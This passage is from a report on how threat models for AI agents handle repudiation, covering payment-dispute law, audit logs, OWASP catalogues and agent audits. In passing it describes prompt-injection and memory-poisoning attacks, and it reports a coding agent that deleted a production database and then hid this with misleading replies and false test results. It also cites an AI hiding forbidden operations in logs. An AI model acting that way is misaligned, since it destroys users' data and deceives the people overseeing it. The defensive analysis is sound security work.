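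The rule for credit cards is different. According to Goodwin, a payment is authorised if whoever initiated it had actual, implied or apparent authority, and this arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. Cardholders still have a separate right to dispute purchases of goods.

Article 72 of the European Union's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), which is still in force, applies when a payer denies having authorised a payment. The payment provider must prove that the payment was authenticated, accurately recorded and unaffected by a technical failure. A record that someone used the payer's card or login doesn't necessarily prove that the payer authorised the payment, or acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The provider must also supply supporting evidence of fraud or gross negligence. This rule suits cases involving agents well, because a misbehaving agent would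 normally leave a record of a genuine login. The provider may still argue that giving an agent the login was itself grossly negligent.

A new Payment Services Regulation will replace these rules. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) gives 14 December 2026 as the provisional date for the European Parliament's vote, and late 2028 or 2029 as the date from which most provisions would apply. Consumers would gain a right to a refund when a fraudster impersonates their payment provider and manipulates them into paying. To refuse the refund, the provider would have to prove fraud or gross negligence by the consumer, according to Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026). A web page that steers a shopping agent toward an expensive printer seems to fall outside this right, because nobody has impersonated the payment provider.

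FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* predicts that card networks may set the rules for classifying, authenticating and disputing agents' purchases before courts or legislators do. According to Benton, the networks already tend to promise consumers zero liability for unauthorised debit card payments, with some exceptions. That protection again depends on what counts as unauthorised. Chargeflow (2026), a company that sells software for handling payment disputes, reports that Visa's rules of 24 October 2026 added duties for agent platforms but no separate dispute rules. Shops and banks would therefore have to fit an agent's mistake into categories designed for people. Signed payment mandates, which tie an order to the user's stated limits, are one attempt to give shops and banks better evidence.

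### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

Laws can also require companies to keep evidence before any dispute arises. The EU's AI Act requires this for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the "provider" and the "deployer" to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. The provider is the company that puts the whole AI system on the market, and the deployer is an organisation that uses it professionally. In the glove order, the software firm would be the provider and the cleaning company would be the deployer, but these requirements wouldn't apply because an ordinary purchasing agent isn't a high-risk system.

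The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws.

A company that complied early with the AI Act's logging rules might still be unable to settle a dispute. Article 12 mainly concerns detecting risks and monitoring the system, so a compliant log might not contain the user's request or approval. It also does not require an independent record. The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short for payments. Under PSD2, a payer can report an unauthorised payment up to 13 months after the debit, so an engineer who applied that minimum to a shopping agent could delete the evidence seven months before the deadline for complaints.

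### The Post Office Horizon case

Keeping a log for longer doesn't help if the log is wrong. From 1999, British post offices kept their accounts on Horizon, a computer system supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office held the self-employed sub-postmaster who ran the branch responsible for the money. Many sub-postmasters denied having taken or lost it. Courts convicted more than 900 people of offences such as theft and false accounting in cases that relied on Horizon data.

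Many of the denials were true. In December 2019, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and that Fujitsu employees could change a branch's transactions remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024.

A rule of evidence had made it harder for the sub-postmasters to defend themselves. Until 2000, English prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been operating properly. Parliament repealed that requirement, and the courts fell back on a presumption that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence otherwise. A sub-postmaster therefore had to find faults in a system that only her accuser and its supplier could inspect. The presumption was still law in January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice asked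 for evidence on whether to change it in criminal cases. The law may have changed since then, which would affect any threat model that depends on the presumption.

The glove dispute could go the same way. Suppose the software firm's log shows that the manager approved 400 cases, and she truthfully says she didn't. If an adjudicator presumes the log is correct, the manager has to find a bug in software she has never seen. The firm's threat modeller might rate her denial as a minor threat because the log supports the firm, even though the dispute is a serious threat to her company, which could have to pay £16,560 for gloves that nobody there approved.

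### Liability and proof

A lawyer might object that the law already assigns responsibility, so security engineers don't need to worry about denials. Air Canada couldn't avoid responsibility for what its chatbot said. Under Article 10 of the UNCITRAL Model Law, using an automated system doesn't by itself excuse a party from the consequences of breaking a legal rule. Contracts and insurance can cover much of the rest.

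The objection is right about some denials. Claiming that "the AI did it" has little legal value, so evidence against the claim hardly changes who pays. An operator that refunds every disputed order also has little need to prove who authorised each one, though it may want to catch customers who abuse the policy.

For most other denials, liability depends on facts that the parties dispute. Even if the rules were clear about who pays for the gloves when the manager approved them, when the agent skipped a step and when the supplier knew about the limit, nobody could apply them without finding out which of these things happened. Arbel and colleagues argue that someone has to answer "Which AI Did It?" before the law can hold anyone accountable, and that this requires tying each action to a human principal. UNCITRAL acknowledges that AI systems may be hard to explain and trace, which could make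 existing law harder to apply. It adds that the parties may lack access to information about how a system operated if an outside service holds that information and can refuse to disclose it.

When the facts stay unknown, the party with the burden of proof bears the loss. For example, a bank might face 100 disputed agent payments of $900 each. Customers authorised 60 of them, but the bank can prove this for only 20. Ignoring the customers' own share of up to $50, the bank bears the loss on 80 payments, or $72,000. With complete evidence, it would bear the loss on only 40, or $36,000. The missing evidence therefore costs the bank $36,000, even though the law assigns responsibility in every case.

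Technical evidence can't replace legal rules either. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) observes that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted its authority. The paper calls this the "legal attribution gap" and proposes a registry that links each agent to a legal person. For contracts, the gap may be narrower than the paper suggests, since section 9 of the American act and Article 7 of the Model Law offer default answers. But those answers depend on facts such as who deployed the agent, what limits it had and who benefited. A lawyer can tell the modeller which of these facts would change who bears the loss, and the modeller can then check whether the party who needs to prove them would have the evidence.

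## Reading how published threat models for agents treat repudiation

Many teams will check their agent against a published list of threats rather than build a table of denials from scratch. The meaning of repudiation in that list will influence which disputes they prepare for. Several prominent lists for agents come from OWASP, a community that publishes free guidance on software security. These lists cover missing logs at length but hardly mention denials.

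OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) describes 17 threats, numbered T1 to T17, and gives remedies for each. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, report that Amazon Web Services and Microsoft refer to this catalogue or build it into their products. OWASP (2025) also publishes a shortlist, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, and a system for scoring how severe an agent's vulnerabilities are, AIVSS v0.8. The table below compares these three documents with two threat models from outside OWASP: NIST's 1999 guide to mobile agents, and the model by Ramil and colleagues that covers owners who disown their agents.

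| Threat model | Is repudiation named? | What the threat is | Adversary | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jansen and Karygiannis (NIST) | Yes | An agent denies a transaction it took part in | The agent | Evidence strong enough to settle the disagreement |
| Ramil and colleagues | Yes | An owner doesn't accept responsibility for an agent's act | The owner | A signed statement of ownership |
| OWASP, T8 | Yes, together with untraceability | Nobody can trace or account for an agent's actions | An attacker, or nobody | Detailed, signed, unalterable logs and monitoring |
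| Top 10 for Agentic Applications | No | — | — | — |
| OWASP, AIVSS risk 9 | Only in a subheading | Nobody can establish the events, identities and permissions behind an action | An attacker, or nobody | None listed |

In the first two models, someone with a stake in the action denies or disowns it. OWASP's definitions instead describe the condition of the records and include no such party.

### What T8 covers

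OWASP's full name for T8 is "Repudiation & Untraceability". The threat occurs when nobody can trace or account for an agent's actions because the logs are inadequate or the agent's decisions are opaque. OWASP's longer description adds consequences such as undetected attacks and breaches of regulation, but it doesn't mention anyone denying an action.

The three scenarios for T8 don't include a denial either. In the first, an attacker exploits weak logging in a financial system, which then records unauthorised transactions only partly or not at all. In the second, an attacker gets a security agent to act while logging so little that investigators can't reconstruct what happened. In the third, an agent in a regulated industry keeps incomplete records, so nobody can verify that its decisions followed the rules. OWASP calls this scenario "Compliance Violation Concealment", but describes only logging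 failures, not anyone concealing a violation. An operator might benefit from such failures, because the missing records could have proved a violation, but OWASP treats the organisation only as a victim exposed to legal risk.

OWASP also applies T8 to three sample systems. For an office assistant with access to a user's email and files, the danger is that the company can't notice or investigate a hijacking. For home security cameras, an attacker erases the record of a break-in. For a system that processes employees' expense claims, an attacker removes fraudulent transactions from the log. That example doesn't include an employee who denies submitting a claim or a manager who denies approving one, though expense claims seem an obvious place to expect such denials.

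A team can also miss T8 because of where OWASP puts it. The catalogue has six questions for readers to answer about their system, and T8 comes under the first, which is whether the agent decides its own steps. A team whose agent follows a fixed script would answer no and skip T8, even though a customer can deny an order just as easily when a script placed it as when a model planned it.

Events that could lead to a denial do appear in the catalogue, mostly under other threats:

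| Event | OWASP's category | Denial that could follow |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker makes a booking agent reserve 500 seats instead of one | Tool misuse (T2) | "I only wanted one seat." |
| A hijacked office assistant corrupts customer records under its user's name | Identity spoofing (T9) | "I didn't change those records." |
| A reviewer facing thousands of requests waves through a fraudulent payment | Overwhelming human in the loop (T10) | "I never meant to approve that." |
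| A malicious agent approves a deletion that the user never agreed to | Insecure inter-agent protocol abuse (T16) | "Nobody asked me." |

All of these denials would be true. OWASP comes closest to recognising this problem in a T9 scenario called "Incriminating Another User", in which an attacker acts under someone else's identity and leaves that person liable. But the remedies for T9 are mostly meant to prevent or detect impersonation, for example with stronger identity checks and narrower permissions. An identity check wouldn't help the user whose assistant corrupted the customer records, because the genuine assistant made the changes with genuine credentials. To clear herself, she would need a copy of the message that hijacked the assistant. Keeping that message is a logging task, which belongs to T8, so a team that gives T8 and T9 to different engineers should make sure one of them takes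 it on.

For T8, OWASP recommends comprehensive, cryptographically signed logs that nobody can alter. It also recommends recording when people override an agent, and flagging cases where someone refuses a high-risk action and then approves it under suspicious conditions. These measures could help establish whether the manager made an exception to the £5,000 limit for the glove order.

The remedy doesn't specify who should hold the logs and the signing key. If the software firm holds both, its signature can show that the log hasn't changed since the firm signed it, but the manager would still have to rely on the firm's claim that she approved 400 cases. The firm could therefore mark T8 as mitigated without resolving the dispute.

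### Where the Top 10 puts missing records

OWASP published the Top 10 on 9 December 2025 and updated the larger catalogue to version 1.1 at the same time. Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe the update as synchronised with the Top 10. The catalogue still includes T8, but none of the Top 10's entries, ASI01 to ASI10, has repudiation or untraceability in its name.

An appendix to AIVSS gives the best indication of what happened to repudiation in the OWASP Top 10. It matches the Top 10 entries to the ten core risks in AIVSS, on which OWASP says the Top 10 is largely based. Eight of those risks are the main match for at least one entry. Untraceability is one of the two that are not, and it appears only as a secondary match for ASI03 (identity and privilege abuse) and ASI10 (rogue agents).

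Sotiropoulos (2026), the Top 10's co-lead, still recommends logging as a remedy. His presentation, *Agentic Security*, advises teams to log everything "with provenance" so that they can audit their agents and respond quickly to incidents. This is good advice, but an incident responder and a judge need different things from a log. The responder wants to know how the attacker got in and what else they touched. A judge in the glove dispute would want to know whether the manager clicked "approve" and, if she did, what she saw on her screen beforehand.

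ASI09, human–agent trust exploitation, is the entry most relevant to that question. In Sotiropoulos's example, someone plants false information in an assistant's memory. The assistant then reports that a payment to a supplier is safe because it has verified the policy requirements, and a finance employee approves the fraudulent payment. SecureFlag, a security training company, points out that the logs in such cases show the user's approval, which can make the agent's role hard to detect. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI09* calls that role "invisible to forensics". This seems too strong, since the employer could have recorded what the assistant told the employee.

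Improving only the logging of actions would make this employee's position worse. The more firmly the log ties the approval to her, the harder it is for her to show that the assistant misled her. In the denial table's terms, the log is enough to establish "It happened" and "Who did it" against her, but it leaves out the evidence on "Intended". A modeller who reads ASI09 only as a warning about gullible users would miss this problem.

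ASI10, rogue agents, includes a case that resembles a false denial by an agent. A Replit coding agent deleted a production database and then, according to Sotiropoulos, gave misleading responses instead of reporting the deletion. The catalogue also lists the incident under supply chain attacks, where it adds that the agent produced false test results to hide the failure. OWASP does not classify the incident as repudiation in either place.

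### How AIVSS scores untraceability

In AIVSS, risk 9 is "Agent Untraceability", the inability to determine the sequence of events, identities and authorisations that led to an agent's actions. OWASP explains that agents temporarily take on the permissions of the users or systems that trigger them, so a single task may leave entries under several identities in several logs. If those entries have no shared reference number, investigators may be unable to connect them. Repudiation appears in one subheading, "Loss of Chain-of-Action (Repudiation Risk)", which covers actions that nobody can attribute to the original agent or user. The introduction to AIVSS says that it provides prevention and mitigation strategies for every risk, but this entry has none.

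The OWASP entry describes six example attacks. Four involve deleting, falsifying or suppressing records, and the other two prevent investigators from telling who was behind a command. In one of these two, attackers use a departed contractor's login token, which the company never cancelled, and the logs show only generic bot names. An investigator who traced the token might well accuse the contractor, who could truthfully deny involvement. The example ends with the failed investigation and does not cover the contractor's position.

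AIVSS starts with a score from CVSS, a standard system for rating the technical severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. It then raises the score according to what the agent can do:

```
score = (B + (10 − B) × F/10 × T) × M
```

*B* is the CVSS score. *F* is the sum of ten factors, such as autonomy and access to tools, each of which the assessor rates 0, 0.5 or 1. *T* depends on how far attackers have got in exploiting the flaw, with a default of 0.97. *M* is 1 if the system has weak or no mitigations and falls to 0.67 if it has strong ones.

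The scored example for untraceability has no attacker. A development flaw causes several agents running in parallel to log their actions incorrectly or not at all, so nobody can reconstruct an incident. OWASP gives the flaw a CVSS score of 5.3, because the system still works and only the data about its work is incomplete. The ten factors add up to 6.5, so the AIVSS score is 5.3 + 4.7 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 8.26, which rounds to 8.3 and falls in the high range.

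More than a third of that score comes from the agents' characteristics. Five factors get the full mark: autonomy, access to tools, unpredictable behaviour, opacity and interaction among several agents. Opacity is an odd inclusion because AIVSS defines it partly by the quality of the logs, and OWASP identifies the absence of observability as the core vulnerability. The same defect therefore counts twice, as the flaw and as something that makes it worse. Setting opacity to zero would lower the score only to 7.8, which is still high.

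OWASP gives opacity the maximum value in all ten of its scored examples, so better records would lower the score for every risk on the list. For instance, the goal manipulation example would drop from 7.1 (high) to 6.3 (medium) if its opacity were zero. So AIVSS users have a reason to improve their logs even if they never expect a dispute.

The score is much less useful for deciding how seriously to take a denial. The formula doesn't include how much money depends on the missing record, so an agent that buys printer paper and one that buys £18,400 of gloves could get the same 8.3. Partial mitigation would lower the score to 6.9, or medium. That may be fair if the aim is to reconstruct most of an attack, but a log that records everything except the manager's approval would be almost useless in the glove dispute.

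OWASP also surveyed its contributors in December 2025 about the relative severity of the ten risks. Untraceability and cascading failures ranked lowest on average, although the averages for all ten were fairly close. Judging by their written explanations, contributors saw both as problems whose severity appears only after something else has failed.

This reasoning works for break-ins, where a missing log makes an existing attack harder to investigate, but not for a customer who falsely denies an order. The agent followed her instructions, nobody attacked it, and the shop or bank loses money only because it can't prove what she asked for. The missing record is the first failure here, so a team that relies on the survey's ranking would underrate it.

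A team can also use AIVSS alongside MAESTRO, a Cloud Security Alliance framework that divides an agent system into seven layers. In its catalogue, OWASP recommends MAESTRO as an extension of STRIDE for agents. OWASP's mapping lists untraceability as a main risk for two layers, the foundation models and the tools for monitoring and logging. It doesn't list untraceability for the outermost layer, which contains external tools, agent marketplaces and connections to other companies' services.

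The mapping isn't meant to be exhaustive, but this gap is important for anyone concerned with disputes. A supplier's ordering system would normally belong in the outermost layer, so a team that followed the mapping closely might examine its own logs in detail and never ask what the supplier records or whether the supplier would share those records.

### From denials to missing logs

Kohnfelder and Garg's original repudiation category already covered both untraceable users and denials, so OWASP's meaning is not new. OWASP has developed the part about tracing and largely dropped denial, which NIST's 1999 guide and Microsoft's later training material kept.

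There are good reasons for this change. A modeller who looked only for denials would miss cases like the deleted folder, where nobody knows whom to ask. Missing logs are also easier to test for, because an engineer can check before launch whether every tool call leaves a record, without guessing which customer or supplier might lie.

Agents also make tracing harder. IST's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences*, a report on a workshop about agents and the internet, observes that current login and logging practices assume an identifiable human behind each online action. Workshop participants agreed that people's ability to identify "who is acting, on whose behalf, and with what intent" remains very limited. Until someone can identify who is acting, there may be no particular person to accuse, and so no denial to settle. Putting traceability first therefore makes sense for a team that has almost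 no records.

The main drawback is that the threat model no longer covers misconduct or error by the party who keeps the records. OWASP's adversaries for T8 are attackers who exploit, evade or erase the logs, and its remedies protect the operator's records from them. In the Horizon case, stronger protection against outside tampering would not have helped a sub-postmaster whose shortfall came from a bug in the Post Office's own system. It might even have made the false figures more convincing.

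T8 and AIVSS's risk 9 also omit denials of receipt. Both are about tracing what an agent did, whereas the glove supplier's denial is about what the supplier knew. The software firm's logs are unlikely to refute that denial if the cleaning company announced its spending limit by email or phone. Even if the agent had sent the notice, the firm's logs would prove only that the notice was sent.

The threat models cover permission and purpose a little better. OWASP includes authorisations in its definition of untraceability, so a team that takes the definition literally would record who allowed an agent to act. That record would help if an employee denied giving an agent access to the company's bank account. It wouldn't show whether she wanted a particular payment, and neither T8 nor risk 9 requires a team to keep her original request.

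Many log entries, such as the time of an order and the key that signed it, serve both purposes, so for those it hardly matters which one OWASP had in mind. It matters more for the evidence that decides the harder disputes. A security team investigating the glove order could do without the exact wording of the approval screen, and might delete it to save space or protect privacy, but the manager's case could depend on whether that screen said 40 or 400.

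A modeller can keep the benefits of OWASP's lists by noting, for every finding about missing records, who might deny the action and who would hold the evidence. If the modeller can't name anyone who might deny the action, the finding concerns untraceability, and OWASP's remedies are a reasonable place to start. In the glove order, the purchasing manager might deny the action, and the software firm she accuses of skipping the approval would hold the evidence.

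## Deciding whether repudiation can be left out

OWASP's lists mostly leave out repudiation without saying so. Other authors exclude it openly and give a reason that readers can test, as in an audit of OpenClaw, an AI agent that people install on their own computers. OpenClaw can use the command line, files, browser, saved passwords and messaging apps with all the permissions of the person who started it.

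### An audit without repudiation

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, examined OpenClaw's source code rather than its behaviour. They drew a data-flow diagram and picked out three boundaries: where the user's input enters, where the agent hands work to its tools, and where it connects to the outside world. At each one they asked what data an attacker could send across, what powerful operation would follow, and which piece of code stood in between. Then they applied STRIDE, kept four of its six threats and split tampering in two, which gave them five categories:

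| STRIDE threat | Category in the audit | Example of a weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | Prompt handling | Outside text contaminates the agent's memory |
| Tampering | Tool and skill execution | A crafted argument runs an extra command |
| Elevation of privilege | Permission and isolation | A tool runs without a sandbox |
| Information disclosure | Network and communication | Passwords end up in a log |
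| Spoofing | Authentication and authorisation | A request gets in without an identity check |
| Denial of service | None, with exceptions | — |
| Repudiation | None | — |

Zhang and colleagues wrote rules for these categories for two code-scanning tools, Semgrep and CodeQL. OpenClaw's maintainers had published 602 security advisories between the end of January and mid-May 2026, and the flawed code could be recovered and scanned for 446. The researchers used 229 of these to write the rules and the other 217 to test them. Semgrep alone pointed to a relevant file in 21.7% of the test cases, and the new rules raised that to 66.8%. For CodeQL, the rate rose from 13.8% to 75.1%. The audit clearly finds a lot that general-purpose scanning misses, so the only question is whether its reason for excluding repudiation would work elsewhere.

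Zhang and colleagues explain in one sentence why they leave out repudiation. They say it concerns the integrity of audit logs, which is "orthogonal to the implementation weaknesses we target". This definition is narrow. In the glove dispute, the manager denies having approved 400 cases, and the log's integrity is only one of the things relevant to her denial.

The audit also covers log flaws under other categories. The rules for prompt handling include log poisoning, in which an attacker gets their own text into a log. A worked example puts a similar flaw, an untrusted web header written to a log, under network and communication, along with passwords leaked into logs. By contrast, Packt's *8. of Repudiation*, a card from a threat-modelling game, puts log injection under repudiation. The attacker on the card uses line breaks to end one log entry and then writes fake entries after it.

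The classification affects how a team rates the flaw. Zhang and colleagues worry that the agent's model will read a poisoned log and follow instructions in it, or that a log will leak secrets. A forged line could also falsely show that a particular person approved a payment. Removing line breaks from untrusted text might prevent both the poisoning and the forgery, but a team that considers only the poisoning could give the fix a low priority if its agent never reads its own logs.

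Zhang and colleagues treat denial of service more carefully than repudiation. They exclude it because it normally shows up only when software is running, but they keep cases where the flaw is visible in the code, such as a missing limit on input size. Seventeen of the 446 advisories carry the label for resource exhaustion. They have no similar rule for repudiation, though some of its cases are also visible in code. Packt's *Queen of Repudiation I* describes an audit trail that leaves out usernames and links it to two entries in CWE, the standard catalogue of software weaknesses that Zhang and colleagues also use. One of the two is "Insufficient Logging", and a weakness listed in CWE seems unlikely to be orthogonal to implementation weaknesses.

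Zhang and colleagues say that their categories cover weaknesses seen in OpenClaw's advisories and aren't meant to exhaust the ways an agent can fail. They also acknowledge that their data can't include types of bug that the maintainers haven't yet recognised as security problems. Missing records are a likely example, because maintainers tend to publish advisories about bugs that let an attacker do something, which a missing record doesn't. The audit doesn't report results for insufficient logging, but that is little evidence of how well OpenClaw keeps records.

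### A design that requires traceability

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, chose nearly the opposite scope. They designed a checkpoint for requests that one organisation's agents send to another's, and tested it on a simulated group of eight organisations. Their threat model requires that every action be traceable afterwards to the identity and the model that produced it. It excludes encrypting traffic between organisations and keeping the system available under load. They state these exclusions plainly but don't explain them, so Zhang and colleagues did better at justifying their scope.

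In Nguyen and Husain's design, the receiving organisation records what an outside agent did there. If a university's agent reads a student's record at a second university and the first university denies it, the second has its own signed log entry. Nguyen and Husain conclude that an agent can't later deny an action in the log as long as nobody has stolen the signing key. That covers the "Who did it" column of the denial table. The log would not settle whether a manager approved 400 cases of gloves, since it doesn't yet include prompts or a record of who delegated the task to whom.

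The two scopes differ partly because the agents work in different settings. When an agent acts inside another organisation, someone there will want to know who sent it, whereas fewer people care what an agent does on its owner's laptop. But OpenClaw can send messages and use its owner's accounts, so its actions have effects beyond the laptop.

### What a code scanner can see

Zhang and colleagues could have argued that their method can't detect repudiation, as they did for denial of service. That would have been a better reason to leave it out, and it is partly true, because no code scanner can determine whether the manager saw 40 or 400 on her screen, or whether the software firm will hand over its logs in a dispute.

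A scanner can find some missing records, though. Many of the audit's rules look for a risky operation in a function that lacks the matching safeguard, such as a file path built from user input with no check on where it leads. A rule for missing records could have the same form:

```
Flag a function if it
    runs a tool that changes something outside the agent, and
    never calls the code that writes the action log.
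```

This rule would probably raise many false alarms. When Zhang and colleagues ran their own rules on the current version of OpenClaw and checked 50 of the findings, only six were correct. One cause was that programmers often move a safeguard into a separate helper function, where the rule can't detect it. They often do the same with logging. An engineer who sends every tool call through a single piece of code would only have to check that piece.

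An audit that uses only one method can reasonably leave out threats that the method can't detect. A product's threat model shouldn't leave them out for that reason, because its author can combine methods. For example, the author could scan for tool calls that leave no record, then ask a colleague to play the manager and try to prove that she never approved the order.

### When nobody made a record

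Another argument for exclusion is that repudiation duplicates other threats, because the log will settle any dispute if nobody can impersonate a user or alter the log. The threats do overlap. In the security model for OPC UA, a standard for communication between industrial machines, OPC Foundation's *5.1 Reconciliation of threats with OPC UA security mechanisms* counters repudiation partly with signed messages, which it also uses against forged and altered messages. It adds an audit record of what was sent.

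The argument fails when there is no record to protect. Suppose the software firm never stored the manager's response to the approval screen. Nobody impersonated her or tampered with anything, but neither the firm nor the manager can show whether she approved the order. *TW STRIDE Cue Cards*, a set of prompts for threat-modelling sessions, lists insufficient logging separately from logs that are vulnerable to tampering. Its examples of insufficient logging include missing logs of administrators' actions and of account deletions.

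Going through the possible explanations of the glove order shows how much the other two categories leave over:

| What happened | Would work on spoofing or tampering address it? |
|---|---|
| Someone else used the manager's login | Yes, spoofing |
| Someone edited the log after the order | Yes, tampering |
| Text on a catalogue page steered the agent | Partly: tampering covers the planted text, but not proof that it was there |
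| The firm never recorded the approval | No |
| A bug recorded an approval that never happened | No |
| The manager approved the order and is lying | No |

A team that believes repudiation is redundant can easily test that belief by filling in a table like this for its own agent. If every row ends in "yes", including the category adds almost no work.

### Governance and earlier attacks

Some engineers regard denials as a matter for lawyers and managers. This view has support even among people who include repudiation as a threat. In the training video *The threat of repudiation*, Shostack calls it "a slightly different threat" that often happens "at a human layer". OPC Foundation's *4.3.15 Repudiation* says it isn't a direct attack, because it concerns the trust that follows a communication rather than the communication itself. The foundation still lists it as a threat and assigns countermeasures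 to it. IEC, the international body for electrical standards, published the OPC UA security model as *OPC unified architecture* (2026).

The governance argument is right about remedies. An engineer can't decide whether the cleaning company gets its £16,560 back, and shouldn't try to write that into a logging specification. But a contract can't produce a record that the software didn't make. If the contract requires the firm to pay for orders that nobody approved, someone still has to build the part that stores approvals, and an engineer would expect to find that requirement in the threat model.

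A denial can itself be an attack. O'Reilly points out that repudiation overlaps with fraud. A customer who keeps the printer and swears that she never ordered it has a target and a motive, and she can profit without breaking into anything.

A related view is that repudiation does harm only after another attack has succeeded, so defending against the first attack is enough. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025), a threat model for the people and software that supervise AI systems, describes repudiation this way but still keeps it in scope. In one of its examples, an attacker uses prompt injection to trigger a forbidden operation and then hides the operation in the logs. In another, which the paper calls an insider threat, an AI system carries out and hides such an operation on its own initiative.

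This view leaves out the simplest denials, which involve no attacker. The threat model by Ramil and colleagues includes owners who disown their agents, and those agents may have worked perfectly. No attacker is to blame either when an agent misunderstands its user.

Even where an attack comes first, a team can't assume it will stop that attack. In Nguyen and Husain's simulation, the agents resisted prompt injection in 51% of trials without any of the checks and in 52% with all four blocking checks on. Nguyen and Husain had not designed the checks to stop prompt injection, and they used older, weaker models such as GPT-4o-mini, so current agents may do much better. But the checks would have let the hijacked requests through as valid, and the log would have recorded the resulting actions under the agent's own identity. If a user then truthfully denied asking for those actions, the log would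 appear to contradict her.

### Agents whose actions concern nobody else

The best reason to leave repudiation out is that only the user relies on what the agent does. Suppose a programmer writes an agent to sort her holiday photos and runs it, with an open model, on a computer that only she uses. She is both the user and the operator, and there is no counterparty. If the agent puts a photo in the wrong folder, she has nobody to accuse and nobody will accuse her. She might still want a log to help her find the photo, but that need falls under untraceability.

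Few commercial agents are this isolated. If the programmer gives the agent to a friend and it deletes his photos, he may say he never told it to, and she may say he did. If she sells it to a thousand people, she can expect such a dispute. Running the agent on the user's own computer doesn't prevent the dispute, but the user would then hold the evidence, because the log would be on his machine.

The reason for leaving out repudiation can also stop being true without anyone noticing. An agent that only drafts emails needs little evidence of authorisation, because its user sends each one herself. If an update lets the agent send them, her clients may rely on messages she has never seen. A threat model that excludes repudiation on these grounds should therefore list the features that would end the exclusion. Most lists would include sending messages, spending money, editing shared files and letting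 a second person use the agent.

### The case for being able to deny

This report has so far treated evidence as good, but LINDDUN, a list of privacy threats modelled on STRIDE, counts non-repudiation as a threat. Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium developed the list, which consists of linking, identifying, non-repudiation, detecting, data disclosure, unawareness and non-compliance. *Interaction-based Privacy Threat Elicitation*, by Sion, Wuyts and colleagues, defines non-repudiation as a situation in which the person the data is about can't deny a claim, such as having sent a request.

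Open University's *Privacy Threat Modeling Frameworks* gives the example of a woman who searches for nearby abortion clinics in a place where abortion is illegal. The police could demand her search history and use it to prosecute her. An agent would make this worse if it kept a signed record of each search, the prompt that led to it and the pages it opened. The same details would clear a user if a web page had hijacked their agent.

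The two lists also place their threats at different parts of a diagram. Under STRIDE, an external entity such as the user can repudiate an action. Sion and colleagues mark non-repudiation as a threat at processes, data stores and data flows, but not at external entities. The threat there is that the system holds something that could be used against the user.

Some systems protect deniability on purpose. Deniable messaging, which the Off-the-Record protocol made popular in the 2000s, authenticates messages with codes made from a shared secret. Either person could have made any of the codes, so each knows which messages came from the other but can't prove it to an outsider. That would be a problem for the printer shop, but here it is intended. The protection is limited because people also accept evidence that could have been forged, such as the screenshot Jake Moffatt used to win his case against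 Air Canada.

The privacy objection is strong enough to change what a team records, and for some agents it should outweigh the need for proof. An agent that helps people find medical or legal advice probably shouldn't keep proof of what each person asked. A user who wants to dispute an answer can save her own copy. The objection is much weaker for a purchasing agent, because the supplier needs a record of the order anyway and a business has little interest in denying that it buys supplies such as gloves.

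Many agents do both kinds of work, so the team has to decide for each action. It could keep evidence of a purchase until the deadline for disputing the purchase has passed, and discard the record of searches that led to no purchase. MDN's *Threat modeling frameworks and tools* suggests asking whether users can do things without creating permanent records and whether anyone keeps logs for longer than necessary.

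Technical measures can reduce the conflict but don't remove it. Nguyen and Husain store only a hash of what an agent passed to each tool, so that someone can check the log without reading the contents. To settle a dispute about quantity, someone must still produce the original order and show that it matches the hash. Hashes also hide short, predictable data poorly. Anyone who has the log and knows everything in an order except the number of cases can compute the hash for each number from 1 to 1,000 and see which one matches. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that their logs may reveal which organisations deal with each other and how they communicate, and that sensitive data such as student records would need further protection.

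None of this is a reason to omit repudiation from the threat model. If a team decides that its users should be able to deny what they asked an agent to do, someone will bear the consequences when a user falsely denies a request. Readers of the threat model need to know that the team made this choice and who agreed to bear those consequences.

### Four outcomes

These arguments give different answers for different denials, so it is better to decide for each entry in the denial table than for repudiation as a whole. Four questions are enough:

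1. Would anyone other than the person making the denial lose money, rights or reputation if it were false? Would that person lose anything if it were true and nobody believed it? If both answers are no, the denial is **not applicable**.
2. Can the team create the evidence, or must someone else do it? If it must be someone else, the denial is **assigned to a named document**.
3. Would the evidence prevent more harm than it causes, counting both its price and the loss of privacy? If so, the denial is **in scope**, and the team specifies the evidence.
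4. If not, have the people who would bear the loss agreed to bear it? If they have, the denial is **in scope with the risk accepted**.

If the answer to the last question is no, the team can't accept the risk, because another party would bear the loss. The software firm can choose to absorb its own losses from false denials, but it can't decide that the cleaning company will absorb £16,560 whenever an approval goes unrecorded. The firm would have to pay for the evidence, promise to refund such orders, or stop the agent from placing them.

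The threat model for the glove agent might contain one entry of each kind:

| Outcome | Entry |
|---|---|
| In scope | "A manager may deny approving an order over her limit. We will store the approval screen and her response, and send her company a copy." |
| In scope, risk accepted | "A manager may deny an order under £50. We will refund it without investigating. Our finance director accepts losses of up to £500 a month." |
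| Assigned to a named document | "A supplier may deny knowing a customer's spending limit. The customer's supplier agreement requires a signed acknowledgement. Its purchasing team owns that agreement." |
| Not applicable | "The agent sorts the manager's private notes, which nobody else sees. Review this if it becomes able to share them." |

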